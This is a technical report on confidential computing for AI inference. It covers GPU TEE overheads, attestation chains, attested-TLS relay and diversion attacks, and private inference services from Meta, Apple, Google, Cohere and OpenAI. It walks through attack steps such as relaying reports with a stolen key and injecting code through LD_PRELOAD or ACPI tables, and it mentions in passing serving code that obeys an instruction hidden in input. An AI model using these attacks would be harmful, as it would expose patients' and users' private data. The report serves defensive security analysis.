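The staging buffer is needed because the GPU, like other devices, cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. Programmers have to decide which data to encrypt and send through the buffer, and Gu and colleagues note that programmers may miss some.

Two newer standards would let the GPU access private memory directly. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins a virtual machine's protected area. Trusted software on the processor checks the device's identity and firmware and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which accepts or rejects the device. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) then makes the PCIe hardware encrypt traffic between the device and the virtual machine. This removes the extra copying and the software encryption.

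The drawback of direct access is that the virtual machine has to trust the GPU more. A compromised GPU can access only the data the virtual machine sends it when they use a staging buffer, but with direct access it can also read and write the virtual machine's private memory. Intel's design therefore requires the GPU to become part of the trusted computing base.

The GPU, the processor and any PCIe switch between them must all support the new method. Intel includes it in its Xeon 6 processors as TDX Connect, and AMD's version is SEV-TIO. Software support has come later. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used only staging buffers with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, and that Linux gained initial support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026. When Asad and Grunseid ran their tests in June 2026, the hardware and driver support they needed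 was not yet available.

TDISP is an industry standard, so other AI chip makers can adopt it. But NVIDIA's engines and keys are its own, and the tests of its GPUs do not show how well Google's TPUs or AMD's accelerators protect data. Researchers have also designed confidential modes for other kinds of AI processors, where they generally had more freedom to change the hardware than they do with commercial GPUs.

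### NVIDIA's 98% figure

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) advertises confidential computing at "98% of performance". The company tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight language model, on a B300 server with confidential mode on and off. Prompts were 1,024 or 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) long, answers were 1,024 tokens long, and the server handled between 4 and 256 requests at once.

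Throughput, the number of tokens the system produced per second, fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. The system kept at least 98% of its normal throughput in only two of the 14 combinations. The average loss was 3.9%, with a loss of 4.9% for short prompts and 2.8% for long ones. In the text, NVIDIA describes the result more carefully as "up to 98%". Keeping an average of 96% would still be a good result for most customers.

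NVIDIA also lists among its measurements the time to first token, which is how long a user waits before the answer starts to appear. It introduces its results table as including this figure, but the table omits it. A doctor waiting for a summary might notice this delay more than a small fall in throughput, and tests by others suggest that the two can differ considerably.

### Why many short tasks cost more than a few long ones

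GPU arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. Yin and Wang measured a difference of 0.2% when a B300 multiplied large matrices. The slowdown comes from communication, because the processor has to send the GPU an encrypted command for each task.

Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, about 12 microseconds more. The extra time is the same however long the task is. Suppose a GPU has 4,000 microseconds of arithmetic to do and has to wait for each command before it can start the next task:

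| | 200 short tasks | 2 long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 200 × 20 = 4,000 µs | 2 × 2,000 = 4,000 µs |
| Extra time for commands | 200 × 12 = 2,400 µs | 2 × 12 = 24 µs |
| Added by confidential mode | 60% | 0.6% |

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token can require well over a hundred short tasks. Asad and Grunseid imitated this with a test program that sent 181 commands per step. Confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. When they used a CUDA graph, which records a series of tasks so the processor can submit them all at once, the step took only 1.04 times as long.

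The 12 microseconds per command account for only part of the slowdown. For 181 commands they add up to about 2,200 microseconds, but the measured increase was about 3,700. Asad and Grunseid describe 12 microseconds as a minimum, and they measured 31 on a system with eight GPUs.

Processing requests from many users together also reduces the relative overhead, because each task then contains more arithmetic while the number of commands stays about the same.

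### Software that expects to do two things at once

Serving software normally saves time by having the GPU calculate the next token while the previous one is copied to the CPU. Confidential mode interferes with this overlap because a program that starts a copy has to wait for it to finish. Yin and Wang found that small copies sent through 16 parallel streams went no faster than through one.

Throughput can fall sharply when the software has not been adapted. Asad and Grunseid ran an 8-billion-weight model on one B200 with a standard version of SGLang, a popular serving program, and lost 34% to 39% of throughput. They then moved the waiting to a background thread and made several smaller changes. After that, a 72-billion-weight model on the same type of GPU generally ran within about 1% of its normal speed, although the largest slowdown was 6.5%.

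A simpler fix recovers part of the loss. Yin and Wang tested vLLM, another widely used serving program, on a B300. Confidential mode cut its output from 4,522 tokens per second to 3,550. Overlapping helps in normal mode but slows vLLM in confidential mode, and turning it off with a single setting raised output to 4,104.

The two teams disagree about some of the causes. Asad and Grunseid attribute most of vLLM's slowdown to the overhead of sending commands. Yin and Wang ruled that out in their own tests and traced the slowdown to small memory copies. They used different GPUs, models and software settings, so both teams may be right about their own systems. Engineers need to measure their own service before choosing a fix.

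### Moving data between GPUs and loading models

Encrypting NVLink slows transfers between GPUs, and better serving software cannot remove the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid found that transfers between B200s were 11% to 18% slower, depending on the method, and that very small writes took about four times as long. Their results contradict a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performance NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, which says that performance will not degrade because the encryption hardware runs at or near the link's full speed.

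These delays matter only when the GPUs are waiting for each other's data. With a 229-billion-weight model on eight B200s, the overall performance loss was about 3% when prompts were 1,024 tokens long and answers 2,048, and 14% when answers were only 256 tokens. The GPUs exchange much more data to process a prompt than to generate each token, so a long answer spreads the prompt's delay over more output.

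The hospital's service resembles the case with the larger loss, because it turns long notes into short summaries. Dividing the model differently could reduce the loss. With four GPUs instead of eight, the loss on long answers fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and the system kept 94% of its throughput, but the loss on 256-token answers stayed at about 15%.

Training requires even more communication between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that, with the protection on, training steps on eight B200s took 11% to 13% longer in two set-ups and 24% longer in a third that used 8-bit numbers. If a developer wanted to hide its weights from its own staff during training, the whole run would be slowed this much.

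Loading a model is also slower because every weight passes through the staging buffer. Yin and Wang measured transfer speeds from processor to GPU of 55 gigabytes per second in normal mode and 11 in confidential mode. At those speeds, a 14-gigabyte model takes about 1.2 seconds to load in confidential mode, instead of a quarter of a second. The delay hardly matters if the model stays on the GPU for days.

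Poor loading software can cause much longer delays. In confidential mode, vLLM's default method took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a model with 59 gibibytes of weights. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several encrypted connections in advance and using them in parallel. Encryption alone doesn't explain the 287 seconds, because the link could have carried all the weights in under six seconds.

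Services that keep moving data in and out of the GPU incur the overhead repeatedly. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, ran several models on one H100 and swapped them in and out of its memory. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher in normal mode, so confidential mode reduced it by roughly 31% to 41%.

### What a customer should expect

NVIDIA's table omits time to first token. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured it for two models on Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Confidential mode increased it by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. They also report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided the difference by confidential-mode throughput. Dividing by normal-mode throughput, as in NVIDIA's test, gives losses of 15% and 17.5%.

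The table puts the main results on that common basis. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Measured by | System | Throughput lost | Increase in time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server, adapted software | 1.0–7.5% | Listed but not given |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, adapted software, long answers | About 3% | – |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, adapted software, short answers | 14% | – |
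| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, bundled commands, no overlapping | 2–3% | 4–10% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 34–39% | 58% with 64 requests at once |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, standard software, heavy load | 13–28% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 on Google Cloud | 15–17.5% | 22–28% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100, swapping models | 31–41% | – |

NVIDIA's low figures are believable, since Asad and Grunseid got similar ones with adapted software, but they show what a well-tuned service can achieve. A hospital that rents a confidential GPU and installs standard software could lose several times as much performance. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main eight-GPU measurement five times in each of two sessions, which makes it more reliable than most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures, which come from single runs.

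A service that normally needs 100 GPUs would need about 103 with a 3% throughput loss and 154 with a 35% loss. Each GPU may also reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. Wang and colleagues found that the larger of their two models stopped gaining throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 in normal mode. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity on similar systems and then testing with real traffic.

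Confidential mode makes that tuning harder. It turns off the GPU's performance counters, which engineers use to find where a program loses time, because they could help an attacker infer what the program is doing. NVIDIA provides a development mode that keeps both encryption and the counters on, so engineers can look for slowdowns before any patient data reaches the machine.

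## What a hardware-signed report proves

Before the hospital sends a note, it has only a network address. It needs evidence that the address leads to a confidential virtual machine and a GPU in confidential mode, both running the expected software. The hospital gets this evidence through remote attestation, in which it checks a report signed by the chip.

### Checking the processor

AMD fuses a different secret into each processor at the factory. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which documents a service built on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, explains that the chip's security processor combines this secret with the version numbers of its firmware to derive a signing key. The key changes when the firmware changes, so a chip with old firmware cannot sign with the key for a newer version.

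The hospital recognises the key through a chain of certificates, each a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner. AMD uses its root key to sign the certificate for an intermediate key, and uses the intermediate key to sign the certificate for the chip's key. The hospital's software stores its own copy of AMD's root key and a list of intermediate certificates that AMD has revoked.

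The check then runs as follows:

1. The hospital's software sends the server a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The confidential virtual machine creates a key pair for the connection and hashes the public key together with the nonce.
3. The security processor puts this hash into a report, adds the measurement of the virtual machine's start-up code and the firmware version, and signs the whole.
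4. The hospital's software checks the certificates and the signature.
5. It recomputes the hash from the nonce it sent and the public key it received, and compares the result with the report.
6. It compares the measurement with a reference value, the known-good measurement for that software, and the firmware version with the minimum it accepts.

The nonce shows that the report is new. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that before the audit, reports from Meta's service contained no random value from the user's phone. An attacker who broke into a TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys, set up a fake server anywhere and shown users the same report indefinitely. Meta added a nonce before launch.

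The auditors also found that the service took the firmware version from the report, where compromised old firmware could have written a false one. Meta now checks the version in the chip's certificate, which AMD signs and firmware cannot change.

### Checking the GPU

A program inside the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU on the hospital's behalf. Gu and colleagues traced the procedure on an H100. NVIDIA burns a device identity key into each GPU at manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines a secret stored in its fuses with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign the reports.

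Five certificates connect this key to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. The NVIDIA driver supplies the other three, for the provisioner, the GPU model and the root. The checking program replaces the supplied root certificate with its own copy, so a tampered driver cannot introduce a false root. The program also uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

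The GPU's report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The program uses those versions to fetch the matching files of reference values from NVIDIA, checks NVIDIA's signatures on them, and compares each record with its reference value. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails the check. If they all match, the virtual machine can switch the GPU to its ready state.

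The hospital learns indirectly whether the GPU passed its check. The program that checks the GPU is part of the code that the processor measured. In Meta's system, that code shuts down the virtual machine if the GPU fails, so a user who recognises the processor's measurement also knows that the GPU passed.

NVIDIA supplies the root certificate, the revocation status and the reference values. Most of the firmware the hashes cover is closed source. A GPU that passes is therefore running firmware that NVIDIA approves but that outsiders may not have examined.

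### Releasing the key

The developer can use the same evidence to protect its weights through key release, which means encrypting them and withholding the key until attestation succeeds. Confidential AI, which sells such a system, describes the steps in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*. The developer sends the encrypted weights to the server's storage. It gives the decryption key, with a policy stating which software may have it, to a key broker, a program that runs in its own confidential virtual machine. The model-serving program sends the broker a report. If the report satisfies the policy, the broker releases the key, and the model-serving program decrypts the weights in protected memory. The cloud company can copy the encrypted file but cannot use it.

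The policy has to identify the right program, and the launch measurement may not be enough to do this. Confidential AI's system starts one virtual machine and later loads several containers with separate applications. The launch measurement covers the virtual machine but not the containers, because they aren't known at launch. Two containers on the same machine therefore have the same report, and a broker that checked only the launch measurement might give one customer's key to another customer's program. Confidential AI had to add a separate way to identify each workload. Its policy covers both the program file and its startup settings, since the same program with different settings might write the weights to disk.

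### From a valid report to private data

A provider that advertises attestation invites the hospital to infer that its data is private because the report is valid. That inference holds only if five further premises are true.

| Premise | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| 1. The chip is genuine and its signing key is still secret | An attacker extracts a signing key and forges reports |
| 2. Isolation holds against the host | An attacker reads protected memory through a hardware or software flaw |
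| 3. The measured code is the code that someone reviewed | Nobody can match the hash to reviewed source code, or an unmeasured input changes what the code does |
| 4. That code does not itself leak or misuse data | The program writes notes to a log, or obeys an instruction hidden in one |
| 5. The encrypted connection ends in the attested machine | An attacker shows the hospital a genuine machine's report but receives the notes elsewhere |

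In each of these failures, the report can still pass all the checks. A forged report carries a correct signature because the attacker has the real key. A program that logs patient notes has the same hash before and after someone discovers the logging. Revocation helps with a stolen signing key, but only after the manufacturer learns of the theft.

The report gives the hospital direct evidence that a genuine chip with certain firmware started code with a certain hash. The hospital needs other evidence that the key is still secret, that isolation works and that the code behaves properly. The rest of the argument depends on how the developer publishes its software and how the connection is set up.

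### Connecting a hash to reviewed code

A hash identifies a program exactly but doesn't show what the program does. If the hospital gets its reference value from the developer, a match with the report shows only that the server runs what the developer intended, which is not enough if the hospital distrusts the developer.

Published source code lets the hospital, or an expert it trusts, read the program. But the server runs a compiled file, and the hospital has to know that this file came from that source. A reproducible build makes this possible to check, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, and so an identical hash. An independent reviewer can build the program, hash it and confirm the reference value without relying on the developer. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because details such as the time of compilation end up in the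 file.

The developer could also publish trustworthy code, run it for nearly everyone, and give one hospital a special version with a matching reference value. If the hospital's software accepts only hashes listed in a public log, where entries can be added but not removed, the special version's hash must appear there too. The log does not prevent the developer from running bad code, but it leaves a record that researchers can find.

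Meta's service uses some of these measures. Cloudflare keeps the log, and users' phones reject software without proof that it has been logged. Meta makes the logged program files available to eligible researchers but keeps the model weights and system prompts private. Meta notes that the log is not a Merkle tree, which would let outsiders detect changes to old entries, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it. According to Trail of Bits, the virtual machine images are still difficult to reproduce fully.

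Even a reproducible hash covers only what the machine measured. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system loaded a configuration file after taking the measurement. An insider could have added a setting to the file called LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load an extra library when a program starts. That library could have sent every message to another server while the report stayed valid. Meta now rejects dangerous settings and restricts the characters allowed in the others.

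The host also gives the virtual machine its ACPI tables, which describe the available hardware. Meta's system left these tables out of its measurement, so a hostile hypervisor could have added fake devices with access to protected memory. The tables can also contain small programs. GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) reports that a hostile host could run its own code inside virtual machines protected by Edgeless Systems' product Contrast, because the guest's Linux kernel executed any program in the tables.

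These flaws were in products designed to withstand a hostile host. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's service, eight of them severe. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 fully and four partly, and it left eight minor ones with a justification for each. The auditors regard the problems as implementation mistakes rather than flaws in the idea of a TEE, but they expect other services to repeat them. A hospital should therefore ask what the measurement leaves out as well as whether the code is public.

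### Where the encrypted connection ends

The notes travel over TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure websites. In the opening handshake, each side contributes half of a key exchange, and both derive a shared secret from the halves. The server also presents a certificate and signs the exchange with the matching private key. Attested TLS adds the hardware report, and the hospital then needs to know that the report describes the machine at the other end of the connection.

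Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that two designs, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft standard, did not prove whose server the client had reached. Both send the report in place of the usual certificate, so the client checks only what software the server runs. An attacker can divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. If that machine's isolation is sound, a hospital's notes may still be safe there. But an attacker who has broken a single TEE, perhaps on a machine they own, could divert every hospital's connection to it.

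A second attack, the relay attack, remains possible even when diversion is fixed. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) studied designs that send the report during the handshake and include in it a value from the connection, which is meant to tie the report to that connection. They modelled seven choices of value in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, and found that all seven allowed a relay.

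| Value placed in the report | Used by |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's service, originally |
| Separate attestation nonce | – |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's opening message | – |
| Server's public key | – |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, the Confidential Computing Consortium's demonstration code, Meta's service after an update |
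| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | A draft standard |

None of these values is a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. If the report contains just a nonce, an attacker between the hospital and the server can pass the nonce to a genuine machine, collect its report and hand that to the hospital. Including the server's public key makes the attack harder, because the attacker then needs the matching private key:

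1. The hospital's software sends its opening message and nonce, and the attacker forwards them to the genuine machine.
2. The genuine machine returns a report that contains the hash of the nonce and its public key.
3. The attacker, who has stolen the private key, completes the handshake with the hospital using their own half of the key exchange.
4. The hospital's checks all succeed, and it encrypts the notes with a secret that it shares with the attacker.

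The attacker can pass the notes on to the genuine service and return its summaries, so that nothing looks wrong. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe two combinations of resources that are enough for such a substitution:

T and R, or T and B

T is the credential that proves the service's identity. R is access to a TEE that the client would accept and whose data the attacker can read. B is a copy of the secret that the report attests to, such as the server's private key. In RA-TLS the server makes its own identity certificate, so an attacker can make T and needs only R to carry out the diversion attack. If the private key that identifies the service also matches the public key in the report, an attacker who steals it has both T and B.

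### How serious the relay attack is

The disagreement is about the stolen key. Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, creates a new key pair for every connection. Its developers argue in *TLS and TEEs* (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina) that the protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE, and that an attacker who can extract the key has already broken the TEE's isolation. Sakurai similarly argues that if the software and cryptography are sound, such a leak would require a physical attack.

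Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, reply that keys can leak in other ways. Software inside the virtual machine usually generates them, and poor random numbers could make them predictable. They point to a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. A bug could also expose the key without exposing the rest of memory, or the operator might supply the key from outside. The report would not show any of this, because the security processor signs whatever value the virtual machine provides without checking its origin.

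The researchers have shown convincingly that attestation adds little protection once the private key leaks, which is when a second line of defence would be most useful. Cocos AI's developers concede this. But in designs that include the public key in the report, an attacker needs both the private key and a position between the two parties to read the notes. If each connection uses a new key, the attacker also has little time to use a leaked one.

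The flaw's official record, CVE-2026-33697, rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10 and the attack's complexity as high. The record lists only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 (OpenCVE, *CVE-2026-33697*, 2026). Sardar and colleagues consider other products vulnerable to the same attack, and most of the makers of those products have responded.

| Product | Response by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw in February, published an advisory in March and changed the design in version 0.9.0 |
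| Consortium's demonstration code | Declared vulnerable and archived in July |
| Contrast | Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July; the researchers still list the product as vulnerable |
| Privasys | Published advisories and moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake |
| Meta's service | Added the public key to the report; the researchers still list the service as vulnerable |

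Sardar and colleagues count 14 published advisories and records, which cover fewer than 14 separate flaws. Three concern the original Cocos AI flaw, and several cover the same Privasys design in different pieces of software. The highest-scoring entry, for Contrast, concerns a policy that failed to detect some substituted software images, which undermines premise 3 rather than premise 5. A later Cocos AI advisory describes a plain programming error that could let the software, on AMD processors, accept a report without the value tying it to the connection.

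The Trail of Bits audit did not find the relay attack. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises TLS, Sardar (2026) attributes this to the audit's lack of formal methods such as ProVerif. The auditors did recommend that designers of such protocols attest a value derived from the whole handshake.

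### Tying the report to one connection

The IETF has not settled on a replacement. The draft standard in the table was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026, but a successor still sends a report during the handshake and allows another afterwards. Sardar and colleagues argue that the first report still allows a relay and that the second makes the first unnecessary. Sardar is also an author of a rival proposal that attests only after the handshake, so this is not a neutral verdict. The rival proposal is still undergoing formal analysis.

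Attesting after the handshake helps because both sides then have a shared secret from which to compute the value in the report. An attacker who runs one connection to the hospital and another to the genuine machine has a different secret for each, so the genuine machine's report will not match the hospital's connection. Cocos AI adopted a value of this kind in version 0.9.0. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* says that this eliminates a significant class of relay attacks, though it ties the report only to the keys that protect the handshake, not to those that encrypt the data afterwards.

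Gu, Chen and colleagues built TLSLatch, a system that works with existing programs. It attests the server's half of the current key exchange and holds back the client's outgoing data until the check succeeds. On a server with Chinese-made Hygon processors, small requests took 57% to 66% less time than with an existing tool that nests one encrypted connection inside another.

Flashbots' *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* explains that the organisation switched to binding reports to individual TLS sessions for security, then found this a poor fit for large systems where delay matters. Producing a report for every session also gives the signing hardware more work.

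Binding the report to the session still does not stop an attacker who has the service's credentials and a broken TEE that the hospital would accept. To stop this attack, the hospital has to restrict which machines it accepts. Meta publishes the identities of its authorised processors in the external log, and Sakurai proposes that an organisation prove that an attested machine belongs to it. The hospital would then reject a report from a genuine AMD chip in a stranger's machine, even if the software measurements matched.

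### Grades instead of pass or fail

The checks so far end in acceptance or refusal. A platform risk score gives more detail, which a hospital may want if, for example, a server has genuine hardware and the right software but its firmware is one security update behind.

In the IETF's attestation framework, the attester produces the report, the verifier evaluates it, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. Miladinovic and colleagues describe two ways to connect these roles. In the "passport" model, the server gets a result from the verifier and passes it to the hospital. In the "background check" model, the hospital receives the report and sends it to the verifier for evaluation. The hospital can also act as its own verifier. If it uses an outside company instead, it also has to trust that company's judgement.

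An IETF format called Attestation Results for Secure Interactions lets the verifier return a graded appraisal. It divides the platform into eight aspects, including the identity of the machine, its hardware, its configuration and the programs it has loaded. The verifier can give each aspect a number that belongs to one of four tiers: none, affirming, warning or contraindicated. "None" means that the verifier makes no judgement. For the server with outdated firmware, the result might look like this:

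| Aspect | Finding | Number | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Recognised machine | 2 | Affirming |
| Hardware | Genuine, but its firmware has a known vulnerability | 32 | Warning |
| Programs | Recognised and approved | 2 | Affirming |

A companion format, EAT Attestation Results, adds an overall status that can be no better than the worst aspect, which here is a warning. The numbers are category codes, not probabilities, so a 32 does not mean sixteen times the risk of a 2. Averaging the three numbers would hide the one problem the hospital needs to know about.

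The hospital can now set different rules for different data. It might send appointment lists to a server flagged with a warning but hold back psychiatric notes until the cloud company installs the update. With a pass-or-fail check, it would have to choose one minimum firmware version for everything.

Grading is of limited use for key release because a broker can only release a key or withhold it. Someone still has to set the minimum grade for each key, and if the software ignores warnings, they count as passes.

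### A report from start-up, weeks later

Suppose the hospital's server starts on 1 March with approved software. On 15 March an attacker exploits a bug in the model-serving program to take control of the program in memory. On 20 March the hospital connects, sends a new nonce and receives a newly signed report. The nonce matches and the signature is valid. The measurement also equals the reference value, because it describes the software that started on 1 March.

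A nonce shows only that the chip signed the report recently. The processor does not measure the program again for each report, so repeating the check every minute would produce the same result. The IETF's grading format has separate codes for a machine that loaded only approved programs during start-up and one that has also loaded only approved programs since then. A launch measurement does not contain the evidence a verifier needs to justify the second code.

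Operators can reduce the gap by having the virtual machine measure each new package before loading it and add the result to later reports, as Meta does. This catches unapproved files, but not an attacker who takes over an approved program without loading one.

Approval can also expire. In Meta's service, approval lasts weeks for a virtual machine image and months for a model. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each list is valid for 24 hours. These limits depend on a reliable clock, since a host that controls the time could make an expired image look current. Meta's virtual machines get an authenticated time from the network when they start and count forward with a processor timer that the hypervisor cannot change.

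Expiry works better for new connections than for keys a broker has already released. If the developer withdraws approval on 20 March, the broker can refuse the next request, but the running server still has the decrypted weights in memory.

Restarts limit the damage further. Meta regularly reboots its virtual machines, which store no persistent data, so a restart removes an intruder whose code exists only in memory. If the hospital's server restarted every night, the attacker of 15 March would lose access by the next morning, but could exploit the bug again that day unless the developer had fixed it.

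## Private inference services built on this hardware

In a private inference service, the model runs in an attested TEE so that the provider cannot read prompts or answers. By December 2026 Apple, Meta, Google and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, all ran such services. OpenAI was testing one with customers, and Anthropic had published a design.

### Hiding prompts and hiding weights

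A TEE can hide the hospital's notes from the developer, or the developer's weights from the cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent aims, and a service may pursue either or both. The user's device checks the attestation before it sends a prompt, while the developer's key server checks it before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

Protecting weights is simpler than protecting prompts in one respect, because the developer wrote the serving code and knows what it does. The developer needs the hardware only to confirm that this code is running and that nobody outside can look in. A user who wants to hide a prompt from the developer also needs to know what the code does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic nevertheless require an audit only for the handling of weights, and describe the user's ability to audit the code as optional.

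For models with dangerous capabilities, a RAND report that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite also calls for defences against physical attack, a key generated inside the TEE, and audited code that does not leak the weights. Physical protection is probably the hardest of these to obtain, because chip makers gave up much of it so that server chips could run large programs.

Apple, Meta, Google, Cohere and OpenAI say their services protect prompts and answers. Anthropic's design is also meant to protect model weights, which it lists first. Meta runs its own servers, so it has no outside operator to hide its weights from. Apple now runs some of its models on Google's servers, but in its announcement it promises to protect only user data.

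### One request from the phone and back

Meta's Private Processing is the best documented of these services. WhatsApp uses it to summarise unread messages and suggest wording, and PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that private chats with Meta's AI now use it too. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a group chat. Meta describes the following steps:

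1. The phone obtains a token that proves it is a genuine WhatsApp client without revealing which one. It gets Meta's public encryption keys from Fastly, an outside company, so that Meta cannot give one user a unique key and recognise them by it.
2. The phone encrypts a connection request for Meta's gateway and sends it through a relay that Fastly runs. The relay removes the phone's internet address but cannot read the request.
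3. The gateway removes the outer layer of encryption, checks the token and picks a server by region and load, without knowing who is asking.
4. A confidential virtual machine on that server creates a new key pair and returns its attestation. The phone carries out the checks described in the previous section and stops if any of them fails.
5. The phone encrypts the messages with a key that only it and the virtual machine hold. A program in the virtual machine, called the orchestrator, decrypts them.
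6. The orchestrator sends the text over attested, encrypted connections to other confidential virtual machines, which run the models on their GPUs.
7. The orchestrator collects the result, encrypts it and returns it to the phone.

The messages are therefore unencrypted at several points, and the web searches described below add another.

| Where plaintext exists | What is readable | Who might reach it |
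|---|---|---|
| The phone | Messages and summary | The user, or anyone who controls the phone |
| The orchestrator's virtual machine | Messages and summary | Code inside that virtual machine |
| The model's virtual machine | Messages and summary | Code inside that virtual machine |
| GPU memory | The same text as numbers, and the weights | Code on the GPU, or someone who can probe inside the chip package |
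| The link between GPUs, if a model needs several | Partial results computed from the messages | Someone who can tap the link |
| A web search | A query that the model writes | Meta and the search company |

Meta uses NVIDIA's H100, which does not encrypt the link between GPUs. To protect the link, Meta relies partly on its speed and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping it. This works reasonably well against a thief with ordinary tools, but much less well against a state that can build its own.

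Web searches are the only part of this path designed to send readable text from the TEE to Meta. When a chat with the AI requires current information, the model writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search engine. The model can send up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, so as many as 500 readable characters can leave the TEE, enough for a name and a diagnosis. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the queries, and the user can read them in the app or turn searching off.

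Some of the models classify text, and even with encryption, the amount of data they exchange with the orchestrator could reveal the category they chose, so Meta designed the system to hide those sizes from its staff. For some features, the phone bypasses the relay once the gateway has picked a server, which can show Meta the user's IP address. In those cases, Meta relies on random server selection and retry limits to stop an insider from steering one person's messages to a chosen machine.

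Meta's engineers cannot log in to the virtual machines. They learn of failures through log messages, and a filter inside the measured code releases only those that match approved patterns. The system keeps no conversation between requests, so the phone has to resend the whole history with every new question and the model has to process it again. This takes more computing time but leaves less for an intruder to find.

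### The other designs

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on a phone. The first version runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that nobody except the user may access the data, not even Apple staff while the model is running, and that no log may keep it afterwards.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple does not rely on TDX alone to stop side-channel attacks, so it also counts the host's software as part of the trusted computing base and promises to publish it for inspection. It keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, and regularly restarts the shared inference software. An append-only ledger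 lists all the Google hardware in the service, which should make it harder to add a compromised machine undetected. Apple said it would phase in these protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

Google launched its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. According to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device level privacy*, its first uses included suggestions on the Pixel 10 phone and summaries in Google's Recorder app. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that confidential virtual machines on AMD processors receive the requests, while the Gemini models run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Google describes the TPU platform as a hardened system with properties "comparable" to a TEE's, but does not call it a TEE, and says that nobody can open a command line on it.

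In Google's design, the phone checks only the front-end server. The servers behind it check one another against reference values that Google keeps internally, and Google issues a secret key to those that pass, so a user's trust in the TPU servers depends on Google's own verifier. As with Meta's service, an outside relay hides the user's internet address and anonymous tokens replace the user's identity.

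Cohere released the encrypted version of its Model Vault on 16 September 2026. Each customer gets dedicated machines with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and either Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Cohere's *Security Model* explains that the customer's software encrypts each request with a key generated inside the TEE. Intel Trust Authority, an attestation service, checks the hardware evidence, and the customer's software reads the result before sending anything. The host can still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they call.

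*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that existing customers pay nothing extra for the protection. A Cohere director told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. Verifying each request would give the hospital limited extra assurance, because even a fresh report describes only the software that the machine loaded.

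OpenAI announced Private Inference on 29 September 2026 and began a small customer pilot on 25 November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service processes prompts in "attested confidential environments" and that the company has set no date for general release. A companion system checks for misuse. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that OpenAI had not announced a price.

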